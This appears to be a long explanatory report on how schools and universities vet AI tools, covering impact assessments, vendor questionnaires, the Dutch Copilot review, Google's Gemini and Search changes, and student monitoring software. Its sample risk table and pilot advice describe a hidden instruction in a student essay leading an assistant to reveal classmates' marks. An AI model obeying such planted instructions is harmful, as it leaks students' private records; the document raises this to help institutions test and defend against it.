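The children's advocacy group Fairplay, in its *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026), welcomes the limits on training and data collection but objects that schools have to execute and enforce the contract, which Fairplay considers a job for regulators. The low number of interested districts supports the objection. Microsoft's Justin Spelhaug replies that companies have to act until lawmakers do. Both positions can be right, since a district can use the contract now and would still benefit from a law that protects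 schools without lawyers.

The standard is at least stronger than its best-known predecessor, the Student Privacy Pledge. The Future of Privacy Forum (a think tank) and a software industry association launched the pledge in 2014, and hundreds of companies signed it. Regulators could punish a company for breaking its public promise, but schools had no contract to enforce. Illuminate signed the pledge, and the forum removed it only after the breach. The forum retired the pledge in 2025.

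A small district can combine the models by adopting the National Data Privacy Agreement through its state's consortium and adding the AFT standard's training ban and breach notice. The agreement gives the district the 60-day deletion period and its own audit rights. A page of extra terms could then cover office software, staff agents and prompt injection.

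## How can a school or university assess an AI tool before and after buying it?

Contract terms help only if someone checks that the tool suits the job and that the vendor follows the terms. These checks start before the purchase and continue until the vendor no longer holds any of the institution's data. In the EU and the UK, institutions record much of this work in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which they must complete before using data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. An assistant that reads every student's essays probably requires a DPIA, because it applies new technology to many people who cannot easily refuse. US federal law does not require schools to write a DPIA, but they can follow the same steps.

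### From the task to a decision

The institution should first write down what it will use the tool for. "AI for teaching" is too vague to assess, because a general chatbot can both plan a lesson and draft a letter about a pupil's disability. *Vetting Generative AI Tools for Use in Schools* (Sallay, 2024), a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, therefore advises schools to review each use of a tool. A school could let teachers ask a chatbot for lesson ideas, which require no student data, but forbid them to give it a spreadsheet of students' scores.

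Suppose a university wants an assistant that drafts feedback on history essays. It should next map the data. The assistant takes in the essay and the marking criteria and produces feedback, and copies may stay in the LMS, with the vendor and with the model provider. For each copy, the university should record who holds it, in which country, who can open it and when it will be deleted. It should ask the vendor for any details it can't fill in.

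The university then decides what the assistant may access. If the standard installation also connects to the gradebook and messages, the vendor should remove those connections before anyone scores the risks, because a score for the limited version would not apply to the one with those connections. The university should also check its own file permissions. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a consultant's guide, says the most commonly underestimated risk is oversharing, where overly broad permissions expose files. IBD (2025), which advises Dutch municipalities on information security, gives a similar warning about shared files in Microsoft's SharePoint. Cleaning up old folders could take longer than reviewing the vendor.

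After reviewing the vendor's evidence and scoring the risks, the institution can approve the use, approve it with conditions such as parental consent, or refuse it. Sallay adds that some lawful uses would still upset families, which is useful to know before launch. Someone senior should make the decision, because the teacher who asked for the tool has a reason to play down its risks. *Konsekvensanalyse af anvendelse af Microsoft 365* (2026), from the Danish government's IT agency, Statens It, has one chapter for the data protection officer's comments and another for management's approval.

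### A worked DPIA entry

Under Article 35 of the GDPR, a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) must describe the planned use of data and its purpose, assess whether that use is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out safeguards. The institution must also take advice from its data protection officer, if it has one. Where appropriate, it must ask for the views of the people affected, such as students, who may well think of risks that staff have missed.

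Only risks to students count here, not fines or bad publicity for the university. The example below scores the history assistant using a sample template from the ICO, the UK regulator. Likelihood can be remote, possible or probable, and severity can be minimal, significant or severe.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Safeguard | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in one essay makes the assistant reveal classmates' marks in its feedback | Possible | Significant | The assistant reads each essay in a new conversation and cannot open the gradebook | Low |
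| A thief copies essays about illness or family trouble from the vendor | Possible | Severe | The LMS replaces names with random numbers, and the vendor deletes essays after 30 days | Medium |
| The assistant misreads an essay, and the lecturer lowers the mark because of it | Probable | Significant | The lecturer decides the mark before she sees the draft feedback | Low |
| The department later searches the stored feedback for signs of cheating | Possible | Significant | A written policy forbids this, and the university deletes drafts once the time for appeals has passed | Medium |

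The risk of theft stays at medium because the safeguards reduce what a thief would get but don't make theft less likely. The risk of a search for cheating also stays at medium, because a policy is easy to change.

Careful people could disagree about these scores because they are judgements. An entry is more useful if it also names the person responsible for each safeguard and a way to test it, such as submitting a fake essay with a hidden instruction. If a high risk remains, the institution must consult the regulator before it starts using the tool. This gives an impatient project team a reason to score a doubtful risk as medium, so someone outside the team should review the scores.

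Microsoft's template, *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025), tells customers to add their own details and risk assessments because a DPIA covers their specific use. A school can reasonably copy a vendor's description of how a product works, but it should write the list of risks itself. It can also build on its earlier assessments. The ICO's draft DPIA for Copilot (2024) relied on an existing assessment of Microsoft 365 and considered only what Copilot would change.

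### Questionnaires, checklists and certificates

Universities often ask vendors to complete the HECVAT, which EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* describes. This free questionnaire covers security, privacy, accessibility and compliance, and a vendor can send the same answers to many universities. The current version has 321 questions, according to *What Is the HECVAT?* by SaltyCloud, which sells software for managing such reviews.

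Version 4 of HECVAT, released in February 2025, added questions on AI and privacy, according to Campus Technology's *Educause HECVAT Vendor Assessment Tool Gets an Upgrade* (2025). The AI questions cover whether customers can turn AI features off, whether users' input influences the model, and whether the vendor can remove sensitive data from the model on request. Vendors must also state whether they limit the language model's privileges by default. A bad answer to that question should worry a university more than a bad answer to most of the other 320, because a small mistake can leak far more data when an assistant has broad privileges.

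The HECVAT records what a vendor claimed on a certain date, in a form that makes vendors easy to compare, but it does not verify those claims. In *HECVAT* (2021), on the Educause Security Discussion mailing list, a university reviewer complained that a vendor had scored itself and sent the result as a PDF. Other vendors refused to complete the questionnaire, which she treated as a red flag. In her experience, these companies were new to the market or to higher education and had immature security programmes.

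EDUCAUSE's *Using AI to Analyze and Evaluate the HECVAT* (2026), an announcement for an August webinar, says that reviewing the answers can take significant time and expertise and that staff are exploring whether AI can help. A language model could usefully look for gaps and contradictions, but it would be working from the same unverified claims.

Sallay's checklist is for schools and mostly concerns the law. A reviewer checks whether a use requires identifiable student data, whether the output will also identify students, and whether it will feed into important decisions. They also check whether the school can explain the tool to families and whether the vendor will train a model on the data. The checklist can show that a proposed use is probably lawful, but it contains little about security. It also dates from April 2024, before the new COPPA rule and California's ban on training, so some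 of the answers have changed.

The guide describes two common mistakes. Vendors sometimes advertise products as "FERPA-compliant", but Sallay points out that no product can be, since FERPA applies to schools. Schools, in turn, assume that telling teachers not to enter personal information is enough. But a teacher may replace names with student ID numbers and believe the data are anonymous, although FERPA also treats those numbers as identifying information.

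Certificates at least involve an outside assessor. A SOC 2 report always covers security, but it covers confidentiality and privacy only if the company chooses to. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the company's controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six months to a year. ISO 27001 certifies that a company has a system for managing security risks.

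A reviewer should read the whole SOC 2 report, which vendors usually share only under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer should check that the report covers the AI product and a recent test period, and note which controls failed. The report may exclude subcontractors, in which case it provides no evidence about the company that runs the language model. An ISO 27001 certificate also has a stated scope, which may leave out the product the school is buying. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 establishes that an assistant will refuse to show one student another's grade, so the university has to test that itself.

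### Pilot, monitoring and exit

A pilot should begin with invented students. Staff can create two student accounts and use one to ask for the other's mark. They can also mention an illness in one chat and see whether the assistant brings it up in another. The school or university should decide in advance which results would stop the project, because people who have enjoyed using a tool for a term may excuse even serious faults.

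*Eerste UT'ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* (Kuipers, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The university planned to give 250 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot from late September, once its data security was in order, and hopes to have findings by the end of the year. Its security chief, Henk Swaters, argues that many staff already used AI and that it is better to provide a safe tool than to hold people back. This is a good argument, but it can be used to justify almost any product, so a university should still compare several.

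After launch, someone has to review access logs, complaints and new audit reports on fixed dates. The institution should also reassess the tool when the vendor adds a feature or subprocessor, or when a new group starts using it. For example, Anthropic became a subprocessor for Microsoft 365 in January 2026. *Anthropic Becomes Microsoft Subprocessor* (2026), by the consultant who wrote the Copilot guide, estimates that updating an existing DPIA for this change takes half a day to a day. The work is modest for one change but adds up if an institution uses dozens of AI tools.

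When the institution stops using a tool, it should export the records it needs and get written confirmation that the vendor and its subprocessors have deleted the rest. It should also disable the tool's accounts and access keys itself. Attackers got into both Illuminate and PowerSchool through forgotten logins, and they could use an abandoned connection to the LMS in the same way.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot in the Netherlands

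The most complete public assessment of an AI assistant for education comes from SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions. SURF and the consultancy Privacy Company examined the paid version of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search an institution's files and email. In December 2024, they published 213 pages describing four high risks and seven smaller ones, according to the Dutch technology news site Computable. SURF advised institutions not to use the product for now.

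The first high risk was that nobody outside Microsoft could tell what personal data it collected about people's use of Copilot. The second was that people who asked for their data got unusable replies. SURF called Microsoft's information "incomplete and incomprehensible", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365's AI assistant* (2025). SURF also feared that Copilot would produce false information about real people, such as professors, and that users would believe it. The last high risk was how long Microsoft kept data about the use of the service.

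The Dutch justice ministry's purchasing team, which negotiates with Microsoft for the government, took part in the talks. Its *Memo M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) records that Microsoft had made no concrete commitments by December 18, 2024. Microsoft later announced that it had addressed the concerns, including retention, before a target date of April 4, 2025.

Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) found in September that Microsoft had taken or announced measures against all four high risks. Two fell to low, but the other two, false personal data and the 18-month retention of usage data, fell only to medium. Microsoft replaces names with pseudonyms in the retained data, but Privacy Company still considered 18 months excessive. SURF stopped advising against Copilot and recommended restraint instead.

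*DPIA update Copilot* (Cornelissen, 2025), an article from a Microsoft reseller, correctly reports that "the red flag is gone", but the new rating came with conditions. Privacy Company warned that the risks rated low are low only if institutions take the recommended measures, such as blocking Copilot's access to Microsoft's search engine Bing, writing an AI policy and monitoring the quality of work produced with the tool. SURF also asked institutions to send it copies of complaints about false personal data. A university that cites the rating but leaves Bing access on is using a riskier product than the one SURF rated.

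Kimmijser (2026), in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, reported on May 27 that the latest reassessment left the rating unchanged, with the same two medium risks. Kimmijser works for Microsoft, but Kuipers also wrote in September that SURF still saw privacy risks. Kimmijser argues that users should check Copilot's answers. That is reasonable when a lecturer can compare a summary with the original essay, but less so when Copilot describes a person the lecturer has never met. He also argues that the data retained for 18 months are used to keep the service secure and working, and contain no customer content. He explains why Microsoft needs the data, but not why it needs them for that long.

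Microsoft has changed Copilot considerably since the May rating, so a university cannot assume that the rating covers the newer features. In September 2026 Microsoft announced a redesign that includes an agent which keeps working after the user logs off, according to Campus Technology's *Redesigned Copilot Will Build Apps and Work on Its Own* (2026). Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (2026) reports that by late October, Copilot's personalisation feature also learned from users' Teams chats, meeting transcripts and emails.

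SURF's assessment covered only adult users, because Microsoft did not sell the education licence for younger users at the time. A secondary school could reuse the technical findings, but it would have to assess the risks to children separately.

### What Canadian commissioners found

The theft of PowerSchool data led Canadian privacy commissioners to investigate the schools as well as the software. Alberta OIPC's *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach* (2025) lists four failings that both provinces found in some or all of the institutions:

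- Their contracts with PowerSchool lacked certain privacy and security terms that the institutions needed to comply with provincial law.
- They had no effective way to monitor PowerSchool's security, including whether it used multi-factor authentication.
- They let PowerSchool's support staff keep remote access to student records for longer than a particular problem required.
- They lacked adequate plans for responding to a breach.

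Remote access is the most telling of these failings because institutions can close it between support requests without a security laboratory. The commissioners recommended opening it only when needed. They also told institutions to renegotiate their contracts, carry out a privacy impact assessment of the student information system, and prepare for future breaches.

Newfoundland and Labrador's commissioner reached a somewhat different conclusion. The education department, not individual school boards, was responsible for the data in that province. Newfoundland and Labrador OIPC's *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001* (2026) found weaknesses in the contract but put more blame on PowerSchool for breaking its promises. The department had no adequate way to check whether the company kept those promises. The commissioner found that the department responded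 reasonably to the breach, but recommended clearer notices to affected people in future.

The department had also collected too much data. Student records went back to 1995, and 244,917 of them contained health insurance numbers that the department had no legal authority to collect or keep. A simple map of the data should have led the department to ask why a school system needed those numbers. Deleting them would have protected students even if PowerSchool's security had been no better.

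### Can a small district do this work?

A district with one IT manager cannot be expected to read 321 answers from every vendor, let alone inspect a company the size of PowerSchool. Large universities struggle too. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT 4 Vendor Assessments at Scale* (2026), a conference session with speakers from three of them, describes "mounting pressure" on security and privacy teams. Official advice still often leaves the work to districts. For example, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Rigorous Evaluation of AI Tools* tells them to review each tool's terms on data ownership, liability and sharing with third parties.

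The Ontario and Alberta commissioners accept that schools need help. They want provincial governments to use their purchasing power to strengthen schools' negotiating position, and to give schools technical guidance or assistance for checking vendors. Patricia Kosseim, Ontario's commissioner, argues that coordination across the sector would improve contracts and monitoring. In the United States, F3 Law's *Procurement Benchmarks for AI in K-12* (2024) proposes that states set standards for safety, privacy and security, so that vendors know what schools will accept. Sallay asks state legislatures to fund and staff the reviews.

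SURF's work shows that vendors respond to joint pressure. The changes to Copilot are one example. Another is Profit, a staff and payroll system that the Dutch company AFAS is changing after SURF's review found 14 high privacy risks, according to Dutch IT Channel's *AFAS past HRM-software aan na kritisch privacyonderzoek SURF*. A single college would have struggled to pay for such a review and might not have persuaded the vendor to change anything.

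Institutions can also build a service together. SURF (2026) plans to open shared AI infrastructure to its member colleges and universities in January 2027. Privacy Company's *New DPIA on EduGenAI* assessed a Dutch AI service for education and found 12 low risks, provided that SURF builds and tests all the planned safeguards. That is a better rating than Copilot's, but parts of the product did not yet exist when it was assessed.

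One risk of central purchasing is that if the central body chooses badly, every school gets the bad product. Newfoundland's department was already a central body and still could not verify PowerSchool's promises, and Austria's education ministry negotiated a national contract without finding out what Microsoft did with pupils' data. Besides bargaining power, a central body needs staff who can test products and keep checking them after the contract is signed.

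A shared review also can't cover which of a school's own folders are open to everyone, or what its teachers will ask the assistant to do. It makes sense for a state, province or consortium to examine the vendor, test the security and negotiate the terms, and for each school to define the task, limit access, run a small pilot and deal with complaints. A small district might be able to document its part in a few pages. If that is too much, teachers can use AI for lesson ideas and other work that involves no student data, and the district can wait for a shared review before buying an assistant that reads pupils' essays.

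## Can a school turn off AI that a supplier adds to existing software?

A school can turn off an added AI feature if the supplier provides a switch for it. Google provides one for its Gemini chatbot but not for the AI answers in its search engine. In November 2026, the company said that schools that refuse those answers will lose Google Search.

A contract can require a supplier to keep new AI features off until the school enables them, but many schools signed theirs before their suppliers had any AI to add. Software that a school bought years ago can therefore gain an AI assistant that the school has never reviewed. If the school reviewed a tool for handing out homework and described that tool to families, neither the review nor the notice would cover a chatbot that reads the homework and answers questions about it. Under COPPA, a company needs new consent if it materially changes how it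 uses a young child's data, so a school that consented on parents' behalf in 2022 may have to decide again. A school that learns about a new use of its records from news reports would also struggle to show that it has the direct control FERPA requires.

### Gemini in Google Classroom

Google Classroom is a platform for assignments and course materials. Google says more than 150 million students and teachers use it. Until August 2026, only students 18 or older could use its Gemini tab. On August 4, Google (2026) told administrators that it would open the tab to students of all ages from August 10. Students can now pick an assignment and have the software add its title, instructions and course materials to their prompt. They can also turn their teacher's materials into flashcards or practice quizzes.

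Google switched the tab on by default only where administrators had already given students access to the Gemini app or to Gemini Notebook, a study tool, and left it off where a school had turned it off for students. The change was therefore narrower than some headlines suggested. But a school that had approved a separate chatbot had not necessarily approved one that draws on Classroom, and it may have been relying on the age limit.

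*Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the change bypassed the vetting schools usually do before pupils get a new online service. Google says it announced the plan in June and that administrators can turn Gemini off at any time. The June announcement gave a well-staffed district time to prepare, although much of that time fell in the summer holidays. The principal of a high school in Plymouth, Ohio, found out from a news story, just as the state's requirement for district AI policies took effect.

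Unlike Google, Microsoft keeps its Copilot chatbot off by default for school pupils, and administrators can enable it only for those aged 13 or over. An administrator who misses a notice from Microsoft only delays pupils' access to a chatbot, whereas missing Google's notice may have given them one that nobody at the school had assessed.

Google was also adding a setting for search history and personalised recommendations to school accounts, including those of pupils under 18. The setting uses saved activity and location data unless someone opts out, Torney writes in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, an article for Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* gives the example of using a student's past science searches to tailor an explanation. Google promises not to train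 generative models on the search history, but a school might not want the company to keep a record of a 13-year-old's searches.

### The pauses in New York City and Los Angeles

In September, a few weeks after the Classroom change, the two largest US school districts announced one-year limits on students' use of generative AI. New York City's limit applies only through eighth grade. The Los Angeles limit applies to every grade, but only on school devices, according to *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026). Los Angeles had already turned off AI Mode, the chatbot version of Google Search, on students' school devices at the start of the school year. Teachers and other staff can still use it.

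Both districts plan to write AI policies during the year, and both are auditing their AI tools and technology contracts. It is unclear exactly what the audits will examine. After the Classroom change, the auditors could check whether a supplier can add a feature without the district's approval, and compare what each product does now with what the district originally reviewed. A list of approved products would not help much, because Google Classroom would have been on it before and after August.

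The pauses have less effect on what pupils do elsewhere, and some teenagers already get around school blocks by using personal devices. The pauses should reduce the data that the districts share with AI companies but could increase the data that pupils share on their own.

### Google ties Search to AI

On November 3, Google said it would reverse its default and keep Search, Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Gemini in Classroom "entirely off" for school pupils until administrators turned them on, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*. The change is due to start in January 2027. For the Gemini products, this is much closer to what critics had wanted, since a school will have to make a decision before pupils get the tool.

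Google Search is different because a school can't turn it on without its AI features. These are AI Mode and AI Overview, which summarises an answer for many searches. In LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools*, Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, said that schools that want no AI "have the choice to not have Search on at all". Google clarified the same week that schools can refuse Gemini and Gemini Notebook and still keep Search.

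Before November, pupils whose school had switched off Google's search service could still search and see AI Overviews, much like someone who had not signed in, according to *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*, Google's help page for administrators. The old switch stopped Google from linking searches to a pupil's account, which gave pupils some privacy. The new switch will remove the AI answers, but only by removing Search as well.

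Google defends its policy by saying it is impossible to take AI out of Search, and Phillips says the two are "deeply integrated". The company also argues that schools asked for more control and that the new switches provide it. To address worries about pupils taking shortcuts, Google is piloting Guided Learning in Search, which leads pupils through a problem in steps and will be the default for schools.

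The claim about integration does not explain why Google could not offer schools a simpler version of Search, even if it is true of how the company now builds the product. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* that Jose Antonio Bowen, a consultant and former college president, suspects that combining the products also cuts Google's costs. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accuses the company of using monopoly power to force AI into schools. Google does have a lot of influence over schools. Chromebooks made up more than half of the devices sent to US classrooms by 2017, and an internal Google presentation from 2020 described winning children's loyalty "early, and potentially for life". Google has said that such documents misrepresent its work.

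In November, hundreds of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to let schools turn off AI features without losing Search. They wrote that the reporting made Google look as if it were punishing schools for not using AI.

The Los Angeles school district suspended AI Overview in Google searches on student devices without waiting for Google to change its mind. Members of Schools Beyond Screens, a parents' group, spoke at a meeting of the school board's AI committee on Friday, November 13, and the feature was gone by Monday. The district calls the suspension temporary, and Ortutay and colleagues think it probably used another company's software. Fairfax County in Virginia has reportedly developed browser plug-ins that do the same.

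Members of Congress have also taken up the dispute. In October, two senators, one from each party, asked Google to explain its research on AI in schools, according to Keith's *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* (2026). On December 1, three House Democrats led nearly 40 members of Congress in asking the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate Google, according to Charles's *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation* (2026). Common Dreams' *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort* (2026) reports that the lawmakers' letter raises both competition law and student safety.

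Parents from eight states sued Google the same day, asking a court to order the company to "eliminate" Gemini from its education products (Associated Press, *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools*, 2026). They filed in Texas and argue that Google essentially forces pupils to use its chatbot (Mion, *Parents file lawsuit seeking to block Google's AI tools in school systems*, 2026). Google may reply that schools can already switch the Gemini app off. The parents' argument seems stronger for Search, where schools have no such choice.

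As of early December, Google had not offered schools a version of Search without AI, and the change was still due in January. The letter does not oblige the regulators to act, and the lawsuit was only days old.

Most of the public argument is about whether AI harms learning, but being unable to turn it off also matters for privacy. If a district decides that pupils' searches should not go to a language model, it must currently stop using Google Search.

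### Blocking, switching or running an assistant

The table lists four alternatives for districts that do not want to accept Google's terms. The first two deal with AI in Search. The other two replace a commercial chatbot, so a school that chose one would still need a search engine.

| Option | Cost | Control over new AI features | Security work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the feature with other software | Low | Partial, since the supplier can change its pages at any time | Checking and updating software that can see pupils' searches |
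| Change supplier | Low for a search engine; high for laptops and classroom software | Depends on the new supplier's settings and contract | A new review, and deletion of data held by the old supplier |
| Use an assistant run by the government | High for the government, low for each school | Strong for the government, weaker for each school | Mostly done by a central team |
| Run an open-weight model | High for one institution, lower if several share | Strongest | Heaviest, since the institution secures the whole system |

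Blocking is the quickest option, and Los Angeles did it over a weekend. However, a block can hide an AI answer without stopping the AI from generating it. A browser plug-in typically changes a page after it arrives, when the pupil's question has already gone to Google and a model may have answered it. Hiding the answer helps a teacher who wants pupils to read the sources themselves, but it does little for a district worried about data. From January, a district would also have to turn on Search, including its AI, before it could hide the AI, so it would have formally approved the feature it was trying to keep from pupils.

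A plug-in needs permission to read search pages, so a badly made one could expose what pupils look up. A district can reduce this risk by limiting the plug-in to Google's search pages and making sure it sends nothing to outside servers. Whoever maintains the plug-in also has to fix it when Google redesigns those pages.

Changing the search engine may be a better long-term answer. Jack Kelanic, the chief information officer for Los Angeles schools, told a board committee that the district could switch "literally overnight". Ross (2026), in *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, advises districts to check the AI features, privacy practices and compatibility of any replacement before switching. This is sensible because other search engines have added AI answers too, although DuckDuckGo lets users turn them off.

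Leaving Google entirely would be much harder. A district would have to replace or reconfigure its Chromebooks, move years of files and retrain its teachers. Few could do that in the middle of a school year, which weakens any threat to leave. A public authority can help by preparing an alternative in advance. *Schools That Say No to Google's AI Will Be Saying Goodbye* (Rudra, 2026) reports that schools in six German states can choose an open-source cloud service.

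A government can also run its own assistant. The education department of New South Wales, Australia, built NSWEduChat for its public schools and opened it to pupils from Year 5 upwards in October 2025. The assistant asks pupils guiding questions rather than simply giving them answers. Because the department runs the service, it can decide which features pupils get and when, and a commercial vendor can't add new ones on its own.

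The department did not build the language model behind NSWEduChat, though, so it still depends on a supplier for the most important part. It also has to protect the conversations of a whole state's pupils, which would attract thieves. A state can afford to employ people for this and spread the cost over many schools. A single American district probably could not, but several could share a service, as Dutch institutions plan to do through SURF.

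An institution gets the most control by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use on their own computers. Prompts can stay on the institution's network, and the model stays the same until the institution replaces it. The institution can also delete chat logs as soon as it likes, unless public records law or a court order requires it to keep them.

The main costs of hosting a model locally are hardware and staff. A small model can run on one server, but the strongest open models need several expensive chips. A university would have to buy enough chips to meet demand in the week before exams, and many would sit idle over the summer. Its staff would have to install security updates, manage permissions and test for prompt injection, because a locally hosted model can still reveal one student's grade to another. If something went wrong, the university would have no vendor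 to share the blame or the cost.

A full assistant of this kind is realistic for a large university or a consortium, but not for a district with one IT manager. Smaller institutions could start with a narrow task, such as removing names from essays before a commercial model reads them. Universities can also copy UMass Amherst, which runs its own platform but uses models hosted by AWS and Microsoft. The university then controls the interface and the chat histories without buying chips, although its suppliers can still withdraw a model it relies on.

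## What additional risks do children face?

Pupils rarely have a say in which AI assistant their school uses, and their parents may not either. Tim Reiland, a father in Owasso, Oklahoma, asked whether his daughter could bring her own laptop to school because he was worried about privacy. The district refused. He found out only through this request that the district used software to monitor pupils, according to Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*.

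Children also type very private things into school software. Bryan and Lurye, reporting for the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, found that pupils in Vancouver, Washington, had used school laptops to write about depression, addiction and eating disorders, and that some had role-play conversations with AI chatbots. A 12-year-old has probably had less practice than an adult at judging how a sentence will look to a stranger, or to herself in ten years. But adults also confide in chatbots, and the investigation does not prove that children disclose more.

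Identity theft may also go unnoticed for longer. Children have no reason to check their credit, so a thief could use a nine-year-old's Social Security number to borrow money in her name, and she might not find out until she applies for a student loan. The PowerSchool thief took Social Security numbers. An AI assistant rarely needs them, so schools should keep them out of anything it can search.

### From a message to a phone call

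A 14-year-old might tell her school's wellbeing chatbot at 11 p.m. that she doesn't want to be alive. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, Rapoport et al., 2025) describes how one such product, Alongside, handled messages like this in early 2024. Some of the paper's authors work for the company that makes Alongside.

Software screens everything pupils type for signs of self-harm, violence, abuse or harassment. When it detects a possible risk, a chatbot asks the pupil whether they are in danger of serious harm. Pupils who say yes choose from a list: they are thinking of hurting themselves, they are thinking of hurting someone else, they fear that someone will hurt them, or another person needs help. The chatbot then asks standard questions about how serious the risk is, directs the pupil to a 24-hour crisis line and helps them write a safety plan. Meanwhile, the system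 emails and texts the pupil's message and answers to school staff.

If the girl says no, a member of the company's clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours. This review is sensible because a frightened child may deny that anything is wrong, but 24 hours is a long time if she is in danger. The review also means she cannot keep the conversation private by saying the software made a mistake.

Alongside tells pupils their chats are confidential unless they reveal a risk of harm, abuse or harassment. That is honest, but a pupil cannot know in advance which sentence the software will flag. The same applied to a questionnaire the company gave pupils. If a pupil agreed that she had thought about harming herself, the system matched her user ID to her name and alerted the school.

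All five schools in the study let parents opt out instead of asking for their consent, and none opted out. Under the Education Department's August 2026 reading of the law on pupil surveys, an opt-out may no longer be enough for a mental health questionnaire. The benefits of the chatbot are uncertain. Distress fell slightly among 43 pupils after one month but did not fall significantly among 85 pupils after three months, and the study had no control group.

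Once staff have the alert, they must decide whom to tell. A counsellor in Vancouver told Bryan and Lurye that the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases, and that families often had no idea their child was struggling. A call home could save the girl's life, but if she had written that her stepfather hits her, the call could warn him. Staff should read the message for clues about who is safe to tell before they phone anyone. If they suspect abuse at home, they should go to child protection services first.

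A call can also reveal a pupil's sexuality. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. The board voted in 2023 to stop using the software, although most staff had found it helpful.

The software in Durham came from Gaggle, which monitors about six million American students. Its algorithm scans what students write on school devices and accounts, and sends screenshots of anything worrying to the company's human reviewers. The reviewers alert the school if they think something may be serious, and phone school officials if the danger seems imminent. In rare cases when nobody answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the student. If a district has nobody on call at night, police could therefore arrive at a student's home before any teacher knows about the message.

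Other companies offer fewer checks. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Twelve reported watching students around the clock, but only six reported having human reviewers. Two offered crisis response by their own staff, who could decide whether to contact the police.

When police get involved, the consequences can be severe. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat linked to her school email, after friends had teased her about her tan. Gaggle flagged the joke, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

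Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the software as intended and should have treated the joke as "a teachable moment". But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring anyone who learns of a threat of mass violence against a school to report it to the police immediately. Staff who believe such a law applies have little room to use their judgement once they receive an alert.

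### Does monitoring software help?

Monitoring software can also read conversations with assistants the school did not choose. According to Gizmodo's *Teen Arrested After Asking ChatGPT How to Kill His Friend, Police Say*, a 13-year-old in Deland, Florida, used a school computer to ask ChatGPT how to kill a friend in class, and police arrested the student after Gaggle's monitoring system flagged the question. FERPA does not normally cover a personal ChatGPT conversation, but a monitoring company acts for the school, so its screenshot of that conversation could be an education record.

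Companies keep their false alarm rates to themselves, so the best figures come from schools and reporters.

| District | Period | Volume | What is known about the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 alerts | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues; over 200 came from homework |
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of enrolment | Many were serious and many were false alarms, but there is no rate |
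| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 alerts | 281 concerned suicide and 168 harassment |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 alerts to the school safety programme | 72 led to involuntary hospitalisation |

According to the Lawrence figures, more than 400 alerts in ten months did deserve attention, which is a lot for one district. Whether this justifies the false alarms depends on how much harm they do. An adult can dismiss a flagged history essay in a minute. But the software also deleted photographs by students in a photography class, and the principal's office summoned the students over nudity that the photographs did not contain. The district later adjusted the settings.

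Monitoring seems to have helped in some cases. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a trafficking victim deliberately wrote messages that Gaggle would flag, knowing that a staff member would read them. Lawrence officials say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. These are the schools' own accounts, and nobody can know what would have happened without the alerts.

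About one in seven of the Polk County alerts led to hospitalization, which suggests that many were serious. But the figure could also point to harm. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, says many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic rather than helpful.

An independent 2023 study by RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks from monitoring software. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote it, argues that more alerts will not prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors. Vancouver's monitoring contract cost $328,036 for three years, roughly the cost of one extra counsellor. A school that can afford only one should probably hire the counsellor, who can also talk to children who never type a warning sign.

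*Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* describes MMGuardian, a phone app for parents that has flagged more than 1.5 million cases of possible imminent suicide risk. No independent researchers have validated these alerts, so the large number alone is weak evidence that the app identifies risk accurately.

Monitoring may also discourage pupils from seeking help. Reiland's daughter Zoe stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. The Vancouver counsellor said that students find ways around the software once they know it is flagging them. If so, the software may gradually detect fewer of the pupils it is meant to protect.

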